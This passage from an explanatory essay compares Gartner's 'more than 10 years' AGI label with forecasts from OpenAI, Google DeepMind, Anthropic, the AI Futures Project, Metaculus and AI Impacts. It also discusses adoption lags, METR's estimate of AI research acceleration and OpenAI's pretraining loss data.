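The result is limited evidence for his view, though. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already answered wrongly, so it probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. This fits den Hamer's argument about probability less well than it fits his complaint, in his profile of embodied AI, that grounding AI in reality is difficult.

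Unreliability also matters less where answers are easy to check. A system can fail at a proof a hundred times and still succeed if mathematicians or software catch the errors. Legal advice and business forecasts are harder to check, so a company may discover a mistake only after acting on it. Unreliability is therefore a better argument against rapid adoption than against the invention of AGI. It supports the chart's label more than it supports den Hamer's statement that AGI is unlikely to emerge soon.

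Lack of transparency also remains a problem. Gartner considers AI observability one of the most consequential developments on its 2026 AI chart. Observability tools monitor running systems for silent failures and for outputs that are plausible but wrong. Gartner calls the market immature and fragmented, and many products cover only one layer of a system. Even a good monitor may detect an error without showing why the model made it.

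The dispute over how to define AGI remains unresolved. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped. Den Hamer is therefore still right that claims of AGI are hard to validate, but this difficulty has no bearing on how soon AGI will come. Gartner's own claim that AGI does not exist is easier to validate. If AGI must be able to do all cognitive tasks, one clear failure at something people do easily is enough to support that claim, and the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam* still produce such failures.

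## How does Gartner's label compare with the timelines of AI companies and forecasters?

AI companies and several forecasting groups give much earlier dates for AGI than Gartner's "more than 10 years" suggests. Part of the gap comes from the delay between building AGI and adopting it. If adoption took long enough, AGI built in 2029 would be consistent with Gartner's 2025 label. But Gartner's analysts, unlike the companies, also doubt that anyone will build AGI soon.

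### The forecasts

OpenAI has come closest to declaring that AGI is here. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took this as a claim that the model is AGI. But Brockman's wording was softer. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

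Other statements from OpenAI fit poorly with this one. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to the blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that OpenAI executives put the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. The company's executives must be using the word in different senses, because OpenAI can't both have AGI and be 80% of the way to it.

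Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has more consistently defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

In its best-known forecast, which is older, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", its preferred term, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all but considers it imprecise and unlikely to come true.

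The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

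On the forecasting website Metaculus, about 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Their combined estimate in early December 2026 was April 2030. The site also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which had an earlier estimate of October 2027.

Surveys of AI researchers produce later dates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Forecasters are divided. Some of those covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030, and others expected it later.

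In *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold*, Gartner reports other people's dates for AGI without choosing among them. It attributes 2025 to Altman and 2029 to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and adds that others consider AGI unlikely before 2050 and perhaps even before 2100.

| Forecaster | Date made | Event forecast | Median or range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI, loosely defined | Arguably here | Judgment of a new model |
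| OpenAI executives | September 2026 | Internal AGI system | By the end of 2026 | Company's view of its own progress |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | System with all human cognitive abilities | 2 to 3 years | Personal judgment |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 | Company judgment |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Trends, a model and judgment |
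| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Trends, a model and judgment |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | First general AI announced | April 2030 | Combined public forecasts |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 | Survey of researchers |
| Altman, as cited by Gartner | Not given | AGI | 2025 | Not given |
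| Kurzweil, as cited by Gartner | Not given | AGI | 2029 | Not given |
| Sceptics, as cited by Gartner | Not given | AGI | After 2050, perhaps after 2100 | Count of missing breakthroughs |
| Gartner | 2025 | Mainstream adoption of AGI | More than 10 years | Analysts' judgment |

### Why the rows are hard to compare

Only Gartner's row is about adoption. Metaculus asks when a developer will publicly announce a system, while OpenAI's executives were talking about a system inside the company, which could exist for months before customers see it. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes the time until a system has certain abilities from the time until it affects the physical world.

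The definitions also differ, and wording alone can move a date by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when all occupations would be fully automatable. The forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The essay *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) argues that most debates about AGI timelines are really about definitions.

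Metaculus requires a single system that meets several criteria. One is a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to expose it as a machine, according to a copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the prediction market Manifold. The test is demanding, but passing it would not show that a machine can match people at all cognitive tasks, which Gartner's definition requires.

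The comparison also depends on the form of the forecast. A median is the date by which forecasters see a 50% chance of AGI arriving, and it doesn't show how uncertain they are. When Metaculus had about 1,500 forecasters on the question, the median was also April 2030, but the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. Manifold's version of the question had an expected year of 2036. An expected year is an average, so a small chance of a very late arrival shifts it later by much more than it shifts a median. Gartner gives an open-ended range with neither a median nor an average.

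Some forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, so their dates don't apply if governments or companies do.

### Converting arrival into adoption

Gartner published its 2025 charts in mid-2025, so the label "more than 10 years" is right if AGI reaches the mainstream after mid-2035. The date of mainstream adoption depends on when AGI arrives and how long adoption takes after that.

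Whether Gartner's label is right depends on how quickly AGI is adopted as well as when it arrives. Suppose a company builds AGI in 2029. If it takes seven years to reach about 20% of its target audience, Gartner's threshold for mainstream adoption, it gets there in 2036 and the label is right. If it takes three years, it gets there in 2032 and the label is wrong.

The calculation also works in reverse, to find how long the lag would have to be for Gartner's label to survive each forecast.

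| If AGI arrives | Example of such a forecast | Lag needed for the 2025 label to be right |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | OpenAI executives | More than 8.5 years |
| End of 2027 | Faster half of the AI Futures Project's range | More than 7.5 years |
| October 2028 to October 2029 | Hassabis | More than about 6 to 7 years |
| April 2030 | Metaculus median | More than about 5 years |
| 2047 | AI Impacts median | None |

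Someone who accepts the Metaculus median should therefore think the label is probably right only if they expect adoption to take more than about five years. This doesn't account for the difference in definitions, which makes Gartner's label more likely to be right, because a system could pass Metaculus's tests some time before one meets Gartner's stricter standard.

### How long would adoption take?

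Generative AI is the closest precedent, and it supports either lag depending on how one measures it. Foundation models passed the 20% mark less than four years after ChatGPT came out, and companies are also adopting AI agents quickly.

Generative AI has been slow by Gartner's full criteria, however. Six years after it joined the Emerging Technologies chart, nothing on Gartner's generative AI chart had reached the plateau. A lag of seven years would be quite plausible for AGI if Gartner applied the same criteria. Three or four years would be a better guess if Gartner counted only the share of organisations using it.

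Spending has grown even faster than use. The AI Futures Project noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, though it expected growth to slow. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption because existing customers can buy more.

AGI might spread faster than ordinary business software. A new accounting system takes years to install because staff have to connect it to older systems, move the data, learn to use it and change how they work. A machine that matched people at all cognitive tasks could do much of this itself. A company would also find it hard to wait for the third generation of the product if its competitors were already using thousands of cheap digital workers.

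Other obstacles to adoption would remain. In April 2026, Hassabis called computing power the largest bottleneck, and an AGI that needed a lot of it might at first cost more than the people it could replace. A developer might also keep its best system for its own research. Courts, regulators and boards will not approve new uses faster just because the software is more capable. Gartner's definition includes physical environments, so adoption in factories or hospitals might have to wait for robots.

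*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* is unusual in forecasting both stages. It puts AGI for knowledge work between 2031 and 2034, and a version that transforms the whole economy between 2038 and 2048. These ranges imply a gap of four to 17 years, but transforming the whole economy is a much more demanding threshold than adoption by a fifth of organisations.

If the 20% share counts as mainstream adoption, a lag of three to five years seems more likely than seven for office work. Adding that lag to the Metaculus median puts mainstream adoption between 2033 and early 2035, which would make the 2025 label wrong, though perhaps by only a few months. A delay in either AGI's arrival or its adoption would be enough to make the label right.

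### The disagreement about arrival

A long lag between AGI's invention and its adoption could make Gartner's label consistent with an early AGI. It would not reconcile an early AGI with Gartner analyst Pieter den Hamer's statement that AGI is unlikely to emerge in the near future, because that statement is about invention.

Gartner's label conflicts most clearly with Hassabis's timeline. His definition of AGI is close to Gartner's, since both require the full range of human cognitive abilities, so a difference in wording can't explain much of the gap. The size of the gap is still hard to judge. If den Hamer's "near future" meant five years from June 2024, it would end in the middle of the period in which Hassabis expects AGI.

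Den Hamer and Lifland's group differ more clearly about what AGI still requires. Den Hamer expected it to need inventions that nobody had made yet, while Lifland's group thinks AI may soon make such inventions itself. They think a superhuman AI researcher would speed up AI research so much that an AI able to do all white-collar work would soon follow.

Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

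In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this evidence concerns only AI research. Success there may not carry over to other expert work, where developers could lack the necessary data. Software experiments give quick feedback, for example, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy works. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains some of Anthropic's acceleration.

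This is a good objection, and it gives Gartner's analysts a stronger argument than their older one about weak reasoning. AI could automate most of its own research and still fall short of "all cognitive tasks" for years. But a very capable AI researcher might also find ways to learn from less data, so the objection supports a wider range of dates more than it supports a particular late date.

Better benchmark scores may not settle how close AGI is. Epoch AI points out that people can expect the same scores and still disagree about AGI, because some think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close it is. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and the company Mechanize.

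### Which dates have moved

Hassabis's AGI forecast shortened over the year, the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*. In April he considered AGI very likely within five years. In June he gave a range of three to five years, and by October it was two to three. The latest date in his forecast moved from 2031 to 2029 in six months.

The AI Futures Project has moved its AGI forecasts both earlier and later. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Their scenario had AGI arriving in 2027, their single most likely year, although their medians were somewhat later. Lifland then moved his median for AGI from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 in January 2026.

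After that, the group again predicted earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. By November, the whole group thought 2027 was likely.

Forecasts on Metaculus have moved much less. The median date for general AI was in April 2030 when there were about 1,500 forecasters, and it is now within two weeks of that date, though it may have moved in between. The estimate for weakly general AI moved later, from December 2026 with about 1,550 forecasters to October 2027 with about 1,700.

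Gartner used the same range in 2024 and 2025, and it is too wide to show whether its analysts changed their minds in between.

### Faster pretraining

The most striking new measurement comes from OpenAI's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Prediction is usually measured by log-perplexity, or loss. At each point in a test text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the pieces of text that actually followed, so a lower loss means better prediction.

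In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity now falls by roughly 14% a year, compared with 2% before.

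This does not mean that AGI will arrive seven times sooner. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, presented as the default but not as proven. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. The steep fall would then be partly catching up, and should slow when the backlog runs out.

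Two broader indexes of AI capability, ECI and MCI, have also stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve. The data are therefore good evidence that pretraining has not stalled, but weak evidence for any particular AGI date.

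The forecasts could also fail for reasons unrelated to technology, as Kaplan's article shows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories stop at common limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures for this purpose. Adopting such limits could delay AGI even if laboratories already knew how to build it.

### Who gains from which date

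AI companies have a reason to favour short timelines, because they need investors to pay for computing power years before the revenue arrives, and a promise of AGI makes that easier to justify. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft attached contractual consequences to AGI, but Brockman told reporters that the term no longer had that role. This made it less risky for OpenAI to announce an "AGI era".

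The companies also know things that outsiders don't, including how their unreleased models perform, so their forecasts deserve some weight. Short timelines have a downside for their business too, because they strengthen the case for regulation and for the limits that Pachocki and Kaplan discuss.

Gartner sells advice to technology buyers, and a cautious forecast suits them because they want to avoid paying for products that don't exist. But Gartner benefits from confusion about AGI whichever date is right, and its page on AGI invites readers to get in touch for help assessing the technology. Gartner also has a less obvious interest in AGI being distant, since a machine that could do all cognitive work could do its analysts' work too. There is no evidence that this affects the analysts' judgment. Their forecast range is open-ended, so few outcomes would prove it wrong.

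The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow the development of advanced AI, and a forecast for 2027 makes that more urgent. But it also publishes its probabilities and its mistakes. In August it judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. In November it admitted that, under even its most aggressive model, there had been less than a 4% chance of the acceleration it now inferred from METR's report. Readers can use that record to decide how far to trust its next forecast, which they can't do with estimates that don't include a probability.
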